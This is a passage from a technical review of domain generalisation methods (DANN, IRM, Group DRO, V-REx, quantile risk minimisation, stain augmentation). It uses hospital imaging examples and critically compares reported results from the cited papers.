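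*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) replaces the fixed formula with a second classifier, which learns to recognise the hospital from φ(x). In this method, known as DANN, each part of the network has its own goal:

- The label classifier reduces the label loss L_y.
- The domain classifier reduces its own loss L_d at recognising the hospital.
- The feature extractor reduces L_y − γL_d, so it helps the label classifier and hinders the domain classifier.

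A "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier makes this possible in a single round of ordinary training. On the way forward, it passes the features on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −1, or by −γ in the earlier paper *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The parameters θ of the feature extractor are then updated by

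θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − γ ∂L_d/∂θ)

where μ is the learning rate. If training succeeds, the domain classifier can only guess. That does not prove the features contain no trace of the hospital, since a stronger classifier might still find one.

### Why aligned features can force errors

In the two-hospital example, 40% of the X-rays at A and 2% of those at B show pneumonia. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share, p, of X-rays at both. The error rate is at least |p − 0.40| at A and at least |p − 0.02| at B, so the two error rates add up to at least 38%.

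For instance, a classifier that flags 2% of X-rays misses at least 38 of the 40 pneumonia cases in every 100 X-rays at hospital A, and one that flags 40% raises at least 38 false alarms in every 100 X-rays at hospital B. These errors occur even if pneumonia is so easy to see that an ordinary network would make no mistakes at either hospital.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates it. If a classifier uses perfectly aligned features and makes no errors on the source domain, its error on the target domain is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains' label frequencies. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. In the example, the bound is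 less than 10%, which is much weaker than the simple count. But it also covers imperfect alignment, and it rises as the alignment improves.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a similar case, with prevalences of 50% and 90%, in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the paper that introduced IRM. They say accuracy at the target can be no more than 20%. This seems to be a mistake, because a classifier that is perfect at the source and flags half the cases at the target could still classify 60% of the target cases correctly.

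Alignment can also go wrong when prevalence is equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each image is a single number:

| | Images lie between | Positive images |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | −1 and 0 | Above −0.5 |
| Hospital B | 1 and 2 | Below 1.5 |

A classifier that predicts disease for values between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors at either hospital. If the feature extractor adds 1 to the values of A's images and subtracts 1 from B's, both hospitals' features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But A's positive images are now in the upper half of that range and B's are in the lower half, so the error rates of any classifier using these features add up to 1 across the two hospitals. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, alignment has reduced the divergence Δ to 0 but raised the joint error λ from 0 to 1.

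This swap is a danger mainly in domain adaptation, where the target has no labels. A developer with labels from both hospitals would notice it, because the classification loss would be very high. The prevalence problem occurs even when both hospitals provide labels. One solution is to sample the training images so that every hospital contributes the same share of positive cases. In practice γ is finite, so a network can keep some of the difference and lose less accuracy than the example suggests.

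#### Aligning each class separately

Another solution is to match P(φ(X) | Y), which means comparing the features of pneumonia X-rays at A with those of pneumonia X-rays at B, and doing the same for healthy X-rays. A perfect detector meets this condition whatever the prevalence. The method is well suited to domain generalisation because every training image has a label, whereas domain adaptation would require estimating the target's labels.

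Class-conditional alignment fails under a different shift. Suppose that at both hospitals, patients with a certain shadow have a 90% chance of pneumonia and those without it have a 10% chance. Half of A's patients have the shadow, but only a tenth of B's do. Then 90% of pneumonia patients at A have the shadow, compared with 50% at B. The penalty would discourage the network from using the shadow, although it indicates the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that in a simple model of this kind, with noisy labels, almost any change in the mix of inputs rules out every informative feature.

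### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM would accept the shadow because it requires P(Y | φ(X)) to match. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a cause X₁ of the label and an effect X₂ of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

If σ² is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second, the best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁ in both. The best prediction from both variables is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ in the first domain and 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ in the second. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on X₂, and its error can be arbitrarily large in a new domain where something else determines X₂. Feature alignment would discard X₁ because its variance differs between the domains, while IRM keeps it because its relation to Y does not change.

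The full IRM problem is:

minimise over φ and w: the sum over training domains e of Rₑ(w∘φ)
subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on the same features φ has a lower risk than w

A classifier trained on these features at hospital A alone would also work best at hospital B. The problem is called bilevel because its constraint contains another optimisation problem. Checking a single candidate φ requires finding the best classifier in every domain, which is far too slow for a large network.

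Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version, IRMv1:

minimise over φ: the sum over training domains e of [ Rₑ(φ) + γ × (dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

- φ now makes the whole prediction, so its output is a score for the label.
- Rₑ(φ) is the ordinary risk in domain e. With γ = 0, only this term is left and the method is ERM.
- w is a single number that multiplies the score. It stays fixed at 1.
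- The derivative shows whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the risk in domain e. For the usual convex losses, it is zero when the scores already have the best scale.
- Squaring the derivative penalises scores that are too large as well as scores that are too small.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is artificial. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, in three steps:

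1. Give digits 0–4 the label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip 25% of the labels at random.
3. Colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

A rule that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in training but 10% of the time at test. The flipped labels limit a rule that uses only shape to 75% accuracy in both training and test.

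The IRMv1 penalty can separate the two rules. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the colour rule with the lowest training loss outputs ±0.7. In the domain where colour is right 90% of the time, the best output would be ±0.8, so the rule's outputs are too small and the derivative is −0.07. In the other domain, the best output would be ±0.6, so the outputs are too large and the derivative is +0.07. The shape rule outputs ±0.5, which is best in both domains, so both its derivatives are zero.

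The colour rule's total risk over the two domains is 0.51, and the shape rule's is 0.75. The colour rule's squared derivatives add up to only 0.0098, so the shape rule has the lower objective only if the penalty weight γ is above about 24. At that value, the colour rule's penalty is 24 × 0.0098 ≈ 0.24, which is the difference between the two risks.

In the experiments, the networks had these accuracies:

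| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM mainly used colour. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the maximum for any rule based on shape and colour, so it probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRMv1 came close to the accuracy of the greyscale network, which could not use colour.

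However, the comparison gave IRM an advantage. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's hyperparameters partly by its accuracy in the test domain, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random settings and a squared loss. IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM, but the IRMv1 run with the lowest training objective had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs 0. IRM can therefore find the shape rule, but a developer without test data may not know which run has found it.

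### When does IRM fail?

**Recognisable hospitals.** IRM compares domains only where their features overlap. In Colored MNIST, any image could come from either training domain, so a network can't infer from the image how reliable its colour is. In medicine, a network can often identify which hospital an image came from, and so rely on a feature more at one hospital than at another. Zech and colleagues, for example, trained a network to recognise the hospital system.

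In the two-hospital example, a network that recognises the hospital can give the same lungs a 67% chance of pneumonia at A and a 6% chance at B. Each probability is correct for its hospital, so rescaling the network's outputs would not improve its scores at either one, and the IRMv1 penalty is zero. IRM therefore does nothing to discourage this shortcut, and ERM would choose the same predictor. Kamath and colleagues cite a similar argument by Ahuja and colleagues (2021) that IRM can beat ERM only when the domains overlap substantially.

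Hiding the hospital from the network doesn't help either unless prevalence is balanced first. Without that information, the appearance of the lungs implies different probabilities at the two hospitals, so IRM would reject it. The three kinds of invariance therefore suit different shifts:

| What has to match | If only prevalence differs | If only the mix of images differs |
|---|---|---|
| P(φ(X)), as in CORAL and DANN | Rejects useful features | Often rejects useful features |
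| P(φ(X) \| Y), class-conditional alignment | Accepts useful features | Often rejects useful features |
| P(Y \| φ(X)), as in IRM | Usually rejects useful features | Accepts useful features |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail when there are too few training domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that varies. If the image is a linear mixture of these features and the learned representation φ is also linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when there are more training domains than environmental features. With an equal number of domains or fewer, its solution uses environmental features.

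This happens because a network can combine several unreliable shortcuts into one that looks reliable. Suppose pneumonia is equally common at two hospitals, and their images contain two equally noisy shortcuts, a marker token and the brightness of the image. The table shows how much higher each feature is, on average, in patients with pneumonia than in patients without.

| Feature | Hospital A | Hospital B | New hospital |
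|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Brightness | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 × token + brightness | 5 | 5 | −2 |

The combined feature satisfies IRM's constraint because it predicts pneumonia equally well at A and B, but its correlation with pneumonia reverses at the new hospital. A third training hospital would probably reveal that the correlation isn't stable. Real images may contain hundreds of features that vary between hospitals, but few medical datasets come from that many hospitals. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor based only on environmental features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

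Arjovsky and colleagues had already acknowledged that their theorem needs a number of domains that grows with the size of the model. They called this requirement pessimistic because two domains were often enough in their experiments. But Colored MNIST has two training domains and only one shortcut, so success there is expected under Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition and is weak evidence that three hospitals would be enough for X-rays.

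Kamath and colleagues give a better reply. They prove that almost any two training domains are enough for the full version of IRM if the set of possible inputs is finite and the domains vary smoothly, in a precise mathematical sense, with some underlying quantity. Their proof for the simpler condition behind IRMv1 requires a continuous range of training domains.

For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs that resemble the training data and behaves like ERM on all other inputs. It almost satisfies IRM's constraint, because IRM computes its penalty only on training data. In a new domain sufficiently unlike the training domains, the predictor matches ERM on nearly every input. If the correlation between the shortcuts and the label is reversed there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

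This proof shows that IRM's objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the predictor memorise them. The result therefore applies less to tasks like Colored MNIST than to hospitals whose images are easy to tell apart.

IRMv1, which uses a simplified penalty, can produce a worse predictor than ERM even with unlimited data and overlapping domains. Kamath and colleagues showed this by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The shape bit mismatches the label 10% of the time in every domain. The colour bit mismatches it 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains, and 90% of the time at test. The table gives the loss of each method's solution.

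| Method | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 25% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an extremely large γ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Full IRM uses only shape, as intended. IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ERM does, because its penalty depends on only one average per domain, in which errors of opposite sign can cancel. In the first training domain, when shape and colour both point to +1, the average label is 0.946 and the IRMv1 solution outputs 0.956, which is too high. When shape points to +1 and colour to −1, the average label is 0.385 and the output is 0.294, which is too low. The two errors cancel exactly, so the derivative is zero.

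Raising γ makes the problem worse because it moves the solution steadily from ERM's predictor towards the one in the last row. Adding training domains doesn't help if colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in all of them. With real networks and coloured digits, the failure was milder, and IRMv1 did about as well as ERM. The failure became clearer when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed shape and colour separately.

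In finite samples, random variation means that no useful feature has exactly the same relation to the label at two hospitals. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by changing how often shape predicted the wrong label in three training domains, from 25% in each to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour. Under the strict form of the IRMv1 constraint, the only remaining solution was to output 0 for every image. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to remove the shortcut but weak enough to allow for noise, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose γ, which sets its strength.

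*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports a collapse of this kind. On two versions of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 trained with an ordinary penalty had a training and test loss of 0.69, the same as a model that gives each label a 50% chance for every image. The paper proposes a method called MRI, which keeps the average prediction within each class the same across domains. The best variant of MRI reached test losses of 0.64 and 0.29, close to the 0.58 and 0.24 of an ideal invariant model. However, MRI is a form of class-conditional alignment, so a change in the mix of patients could make it fail, and Colored MNIST has no such change.

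### Using features that are not invariant

Even a method that found exactly the invariant features would discard some useful information. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, make this argument for segmentation of three-dimensional medical scans. They divide the input into stable features X_s, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and unstable ones X_u. If the unstable features add some information in every domain e, then

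Hₑ(Y | X_s, X_u) < H(Y | X_s)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. A predictor that uses only stable features therefore cannot match the best predictor for any particular hospital.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the stable predictor with one built with knowledge of how the unstable features behave at that hospital. In Colored MNIST's test domain, the colour rule is right only 10% of the time. Someone who knew this could reverse the rule and be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the shape rule. Without such knowledge about a new hospital, the inequality alone doesn't show that a fixed model should use unstable features there.

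The experimental evidence is more relevant. Diaz and colleagues took stable features from anatomix, a network pretrained entirely on synthetic scans. A segmentation network trained on these features alone did no better than one trained on the original scans with extensive augmentation (random alterations of the training images). Their method, MaskGen, feeds the network both the scan and the anatomix features, and randomly hides some of them during training. In a simplified form, the training loss is

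π₁ R(both) + π₂ R(scan only) + π₃ R(stable features only)

where the weights π are the probabilities of each case. Because the network sometimes has to work without the scan, it can't ignore the stable features. Diaz and colleagues prove this under several assumptions, but their proof doesn't limit how much the network relies on the scan when it has both. They report strong gains over earlier methods when the type of scan, the hospital or the severity of disease changed. MaskGen also needs no record of which hospital each scan came from, unlike CORAL, DANN and IRM.

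#### Telling the model about the domain

If the relation between image and label really does change, a model may need to know which domain it is in. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study this case, which is a form of concept shift. They propose domain-informed ERM, in which the predictor f receives a description m of the domain as well as the input x:

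minimise over f: the average over training domains i of the mean loss ℓ(f(x, mᵢ), y)

The description could be the annotator's age, a sample of unlabelled inputs or a hospital's guideline for grading lesions. The approach returns to the original work by Blanchard, Lee and Scott, whose classifier received a patient's whole blood sample along with each cell.

Suppose half of all hospitals follow a guideline that counts 90% of borderline lesions as positive, and the other half follow a stricter one that counts only 20% as positive. Across all hospitals, 55% of these lesions are positive, so the best classifier without domain information labels them all positive. It is wrong 10% of the time under the first guideline and 80% under the second, an average of 45%. A classifier that also takes the guideline as an input can label the lesions positive under the first and negative under the second, which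 gives error rates of 10% and 20%, an average of 15%.

Zhu and colleagues prove general limits on this gain. It is at most the probability that the best informed and best uninformed classifiers disagree, which is 50% in the example. It is at least that probability multiplied by the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels when the classifiers disagree. In the example, they disagree at half the hospitals, where the gap is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points, so the lower limit is 30 percentage points, which equals the actual gain.

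If the best classifier is the same in every domain, the gain is zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual image benchmarks meet this condition, since a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a painting, and that this helps explain why ordinary ERM is so hard to beat on them.

Their theorem compares the best possible classifiers and does not establish how many domains a model needs to learn from. With only three training hospitals, any description that differs between them also identifies the hospital. A network could use it to learn a separate rule for each hospital, and there would then be no sound basis for choosing a rule at a fourth. Domain information is most promising when many training domains share the same few descriptions, such as when dozens of hospitals each follow one of two guidelines.

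## Does it help to train for the worst domain instead of the average?

Training for the worst domain helps when the groups a model does worst on are already in the training data. It helps much less with new hospitals, because a few training hospitals give little information about how badly a model could do at the worst new one.

Suppose a health system has measured the error rates of two tumour detectors, f and g, at four hospitals.

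| Detector | A | B | C | D | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| g | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

f has the lower mean and g has the lower maximum. If each hospital examines 10,000 patches, f makes 8,000 errors and g makes 10,000, but 5,000 of f's errors occur at hospital D, where it does no better than tossing a coin. A health system that can check the results at every hospital should probably use f at A, B and C and keep it out of D. One that can't check has a good reason to prefer g, because it would never find out where f was failing.

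### Group DRO

The best-known method for the worst case is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. It minimises the largest of the training groups' average losses:

minimise over f: the maximum of R_g(f), over the training groups g

A group can be a hospital or any other set of examples that the developer defines in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained large networks this way. Their algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two steps. In simplified form, they are:

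1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Update the network as in ordinary training, but multiply each example's gradient by the weight of its group.

If f's four hospitals start with equal weights and η is 1, D's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.33 after one update. It would reach 0.95 after ten updates if the losses stayed the same. In practice the network improves at D as D's weight grows, so the weights change more slowly. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version adds less than 5% to the training time.

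#### Why Group DRO needs strong regularisation

A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, as are the average and the maximum across groups, so Group DRO has little left to correct. The network can still do badly on new examples from a small group.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. They compared standard training with training under a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stops the network from fitting all the training data.

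| Weight penalty | Method | Average test accuracy | Test accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| 1,000 times stronger | ERM | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| 1,000 times stronger | Group DRO | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, the network has to make some errors on the training data. ERM concentrates those errors in a small group, where they barely affect the average, while Group DRO spreads them across groups. Stopping training early had a similar effect and raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 88.3%.

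Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a tuned constant. On a set of bird photographs whose smallest group had 56 training examples, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. On the celebrity photographs, this achieved most of Group DRO's gain, with a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% against 88.9% for Group DRO in a wider search over settings. But on judging whether two sentences contradict each other, it did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling ignores how difficult each group is, whereas Group DRO keeps adjusting to each group's loss.

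#### Groups already in the training data

Group DRO does best on CivilComments, a WILDS dataset of 448,000 online comments. The model has to recognise toxic comments and is scored on its accuracy in the worst of 16 demographic groups. All of these groups also occur in the training data, though some are rare. Koh and colleagues found that Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. This is a large gain, but 70.0% is still far below the ordinary model's average accuracy of 92.2%. CORAL and IRM reached 65.6% and 66.3%, but Koh and colleagues attribute those gains to their implementations, which sampled the rare groups more often.

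Some medical problems have the same structure. A network that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs does badly on untreated patients, but the training data may include enough of them to form a group. A developer could divide the X-rays into four groups, by whether they show a collapsed lung and whether they show a drain, and apply Group DRO. Someone would first have to label the drains, and the method would not protect against unlabelled shortcuts.

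#### Why the gains don't carry over to new domains

Group DRO scored below ERM on the other nine WILDS datasets, all of which test on new domains or a mix of new and familiar ones. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training domains, so it does not extend to a hospital with a new scanner.

On Colored MNIST, a worst-case objective can still favour a shortcut. The colour rule's highest error rate in the training domains is 20%, against 25% for the shape rule, so Group DRO favours the colour rule, even though that rule is misleading in the test domain. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 22.3% for Group DRO in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), little better than the 17.1% for ERM.

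The worst domain in training may not be the worst one later. When Koh and colleagues tested their land-use model on new locations from the training years, its accuracy was 69.1% in Africa and only 58–61% in Asia, Europe and the Americas. On later satellite images, accuracy fell to 32.3% in Africa but stayed above 55% everywhere else. Koh and colleagues suspect that label shift is part of the reason, because the mix of land uses in Africa is very different. Their Group DRO model used years as its domains, but a version that used regions would probably not have focused on Africa either, because accuracy there was relatively high on the early images.

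### Penalising differences in risk

Krueger and colleagues proposed preparing for domains more extreme than any in the training data. Group DRO considers only mixtures, in which each hospital has a weight between 0 and 1. Their method, risk extrapolation, also allows negative weights. For example, give hospital D a weight of 1.3 and each of the others a weight of −0.1. The extrapolated risk of f is then

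1.3 × 0.50 − 0.1 × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.62

which is higher than its risk at any of the four hospitals. The extrapolated risk of g is still 0.25. These weights represent a hospital that differs from A, B and C in the same way as D, only more so.

A simpler version called V-REx worked better in their experiments. It adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimise over f: the sum over training domains e of Rₑ(f) + β × (the variance of the risks across training domains)

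With β = 0, V-REx is essentially ERM. The risks of f add up to 0.80 and have a variance of 0.03, while those of g add up to 1.00 and have no variance. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for g than for f if β is above about 6.7.

On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's risk differs between the training domains but the shape rule's does not, so a large enough β favours shape. V-REx reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, but with settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test domain. Krueger and colleagues also ran V-REx on part of DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suite of image benchmarks, and chose the settings there using held-out data from the training domains. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 52.1% and ERM 52.0%. On three sets of more realistic images, the two methods were within one point of each other.

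V-REx can also do harm when some hospitals are inherently harder than others. Suppose hospital D's labels are so unreliable that no detector can have an error rate below 0.50 there. The only way to make the risks more equal is then to do worse at A, B and C. Once β exceeds 20, V-REx raises the error rate at those three hospitals above 0.10, and at β = 40 the rate reaches 0.30, with no improvement at D. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and V-REx performed poorly in their artificial tests with unequal noise, where IRM did well.

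V-REx did better than IRM when the mix of digits or colours also differed between the training domains, but it was hard to tune. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings on each of three such tasks with strong shifts. V-REx beat chance in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials, and IRM never did.

Their theory also requires many domains. They prove that equal risks across the training domains identify the true causes of the label in a linear model if those domains include three different interventions on every input variable. Three or five hospitals can't provide that many interventions for an image with thousands of pixels.

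### Minimising a quantile of the risk

Eastwood and colleagues treat hospitals as random draws from a distribution Q over possible hospitals. A detector's risk is then also random, because it depends on which hospital we draw. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the detector with the lowest α-quantile of this risk:

minimise over f and t: t
subject to: the probability that Rₑ(f) ≤ t is at least α, with e drawn from Q

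With α = 0.9, the method minimises the error rate that 90% of hospitals will not exceed. With α = 0.5 it minimises the median error rate, and with α = 1 it minimises the worst-case error rate. A health system could choose α by deciding what share of hospitals it will allow to exceed the minimised error rate, which makes α easier to interpret than V-REx's β.

The developer doesn't know Q and has only one risk for each training hospital. Taken literally, those risks imply that no hospital can be worse than the worst one in training. Eastwood and colleagues therefore place a bell curve on each risk and average the curves, so that the estimated distribution extends beyond the largest training risk. A standard formula sets the width of the curves in proportion to the standard deviation of the risks. Applied to the four hospitals, it gives these estimates:

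| Detector | Estimated median | Estimated 90% quantile | Estimated 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| g | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The method chooses f if α is below about 0.63 and g if it is higher. The 0.78 figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape and width of the bell curve around hospital D, because no hospital in the data has an error rate above 0.50.

If the developer fits a single bell curve to all the risks, the objective becomes

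mean risk + z(α) × standard deviation of the risks

where z(α) is about 1.3 for α = 0.9 and 2.3 for α = 0.99. This is close to V-REx, which penalises the variance instead. As α approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit and forces the risks to be equal, so a very high α has the same problem with noisy hospitals.

#### Results on cameras and molecules

Measuring a quantile requires many test domains, so Eastwood and colleagues used two WILDS datasets that have them. The first contains photographs from 243 camera traps for training and 48 new ones for testing. The table gives the average loss per camera, and lower is better.

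| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

With α = 0.9, the mean loss was 25% lower than with ERM and the 90% quantile was 34% lower. These gains are substantial, and α mostly had the intended effect. But the table covers several values of α, and a developer would have to choose one without seeing the test results. A poor choice can hurt performance, as α = 0.25 gave a mean loss of 2.03. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that the network identified more animals correctly, because the loss also falls when a network becomes less confident in its mistakes.

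The gains were much smaller on the molecules of OGB-MolPCBA. With α = 0.99, the 90% quantile fell from 0.13 to 0.11 and the 99% quantile from 0.49 to 0.46, while the mean rose slightly from 0.051 to 0.053. Eastwood and colleagues emphasise that the worst-case loss fell by more than half, from 16.04 to 7.16. But each test scaffold has only one molecule, so each figure is the loss on a single molecule. The paper's results for IRM and Group DRO on the molecules repeat the quantiles for the cameras, apparently by mistake, so only the comparison with ERM is usable.

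Eastwood and colleagues also tested the method on five DomainBed datasets, selecting models with held-out data from the training domains. Its average accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 63.3% for ERM, 61.9% for V-REx and 60.9% for Group DRO. The gain of 0.8 points over ERM is small, and these datasets have only four or six domains each, too few to measure a quantile.

They argue that earlier comparisons missed the progress of domain generalisation algorithms by reporting only averages. Their own results give this limited support. On the cameras, the average improved too, so comparing averages would have shown the gain. On the molecules, the average did hide an improvement, but it was modest except on the single worst molecule.

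### Holding out a training domain at each step

Another approach is to simulate the move to a new hospital during training. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) does this with a method called meta-learning for domain generalisation, or MLDG. With hospitals A, B and C, one training step might make a trial update using A and B, then measure the loss at C. If F is the loss at A and B, G is the loss at C, θ is the network's parameters and η is the size of the trial update, MLDG minimises F(θ) + βG(θ − η∇F(θ)). For small η, this is roughly F + βG minus a multiple of the dot product of the two gradients, so it favours changes that help all three hospitals at once. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, MLDG raised average accuracy on the unseen style from 67.2% to 70.0%. Without the trial update, accuracy was 67.9%, so most of the gain came from that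 update. But these tests used AlexNet, an old and fairly weak network. In the later DomainBed comparison by Eastwood and colleagues, MLDG scored 84.9% on PACS, below ERM's 85.5%. The simulation can also cover only differences between the training hospitals, and *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, identifies the need for sufficiently diverse training tasks as one of the main challenges.

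### What can five hospitals reveal about the tail?

Suppose a laboratory tests a finished detector at five hospitals that it kept out of training. If these five and a sixth are random draws from the same population, the detector is equally likely to perform worst at any of the six, so there is a one-in-six chance that it will perform worse at the sixth than at all the others.

One very bad result among five hospitals is enough to show that a detector can fail, and the images from that hospital may point to the cause, such as an unfamiliar stain. Five good results are much weaker evidence that it is reliable. If the detector fails at a tenth of all hospitals, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the five include none of them. The laboratory can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least about 55% of hospitals have a risk no higher than the worst of the five. It would need to test 29 hospitals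 to be 95% sure of including at least one from the worst tenth, and 299 for the worst hundredth.

Risks at the training hospitals are even less informative, because the network has already adapted to them. Suppose the error rates at three training hospitals are 5%, 7% and 9%. Their mean is close to the 6.8% average on held-out patches from the Camelyon17 training hospitals. The bell-curve method would put the 99% quantile at about 12%, but the error rate at the fifth Camelyon17 hospital was 29.7%. Koh and colleagues deliberately picked an unusual hospital, but a health system can't expect its next one to be a random draw either.

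Eastwood and colleagues accept that hospitals are rarely independent, since they share funders and service providers. They suggest selecting 100 American hospitals at random, labelling data from each, training with the desired α and then using the model across the country. A sample of that size would almost certainly include hospitals from the worst tenth, but it would have a 37% chance of including none from the worst hundredth.

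## Does it help to simulate the differences between domains?

Simulating the differences between domains can help a great deal when a developer knows what differs between them and can vary it without affecting the label. Stain colour in tissue slides is the best example. Simulation does not help with differences in disease prevalence or labelling, and chemists know few suitable changes to make to a molecule.

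The usual way to simulate a difference is data augmentation, which works by making some of the information in an image useless for prediction. Suppose half of all training patches contain tumour, but the share is 70% among darker patches and 30% among lighter ones. A network trained with ERM then lowers its risk by using the shade. If every patch gets a new random shade each time the network trains on it, half of the dark patches and half of the light ones contain tumour, so the network has to use something else, such as the shape of the nuclei.

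IRM and V-REx need training data from several hospitals to detect that colour is unreliable. With augmentation, the developer supplies that knowledge, so the method can work with slides from a single hospital. But the random changes have to be large enough. If tumour patches are much darker than healthy ones in the training data, a model can still largely tell them apart by shade after a tiny random shift.

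### Stain augmentation and normalisation

Stain augmentation first estimates how much of the two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin, each pixel contains. It then changes the amount of each dye by a small random factor and converts the result back to a colour image. The cells keep their shapes, but the slide looks as if another laboratory had stained it.

Stain normalisation instead recolours every image, in training and in use, to match a reference. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared the two approaches on four tasks, using slides from nine laboratories. They trained 760 networks, all on slides from one Dutch hospital, and tested them on slides from elsewhere.

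One task was to detect tumours in the Camelyon17 slides. The table shows the AUC, averaged over the four hospitals that supplied no training data. Every row also includes rotations, small distortions and random changes in brightness and contrast.

| Treatment of colour | Mean AUC | AUC at the worst hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.177 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 0.954 | 0.935 |
| Normalisation by a neural network | 0.933 | 0.903 |
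| Stain augmentation | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| Normalisation and stain augmentation | 0.956 | 0.942 |

An AUC of 0.177 is far worse than chance and means that the untreated networks usually scored healthy patches higher than tumour patches at that hospital, so the colours must have pushed their scores in the wrong direction. The effect is probably unusually large because the networks trained on only four slides from one hospital. A training set from three hospitals would already contain some variation in stain.

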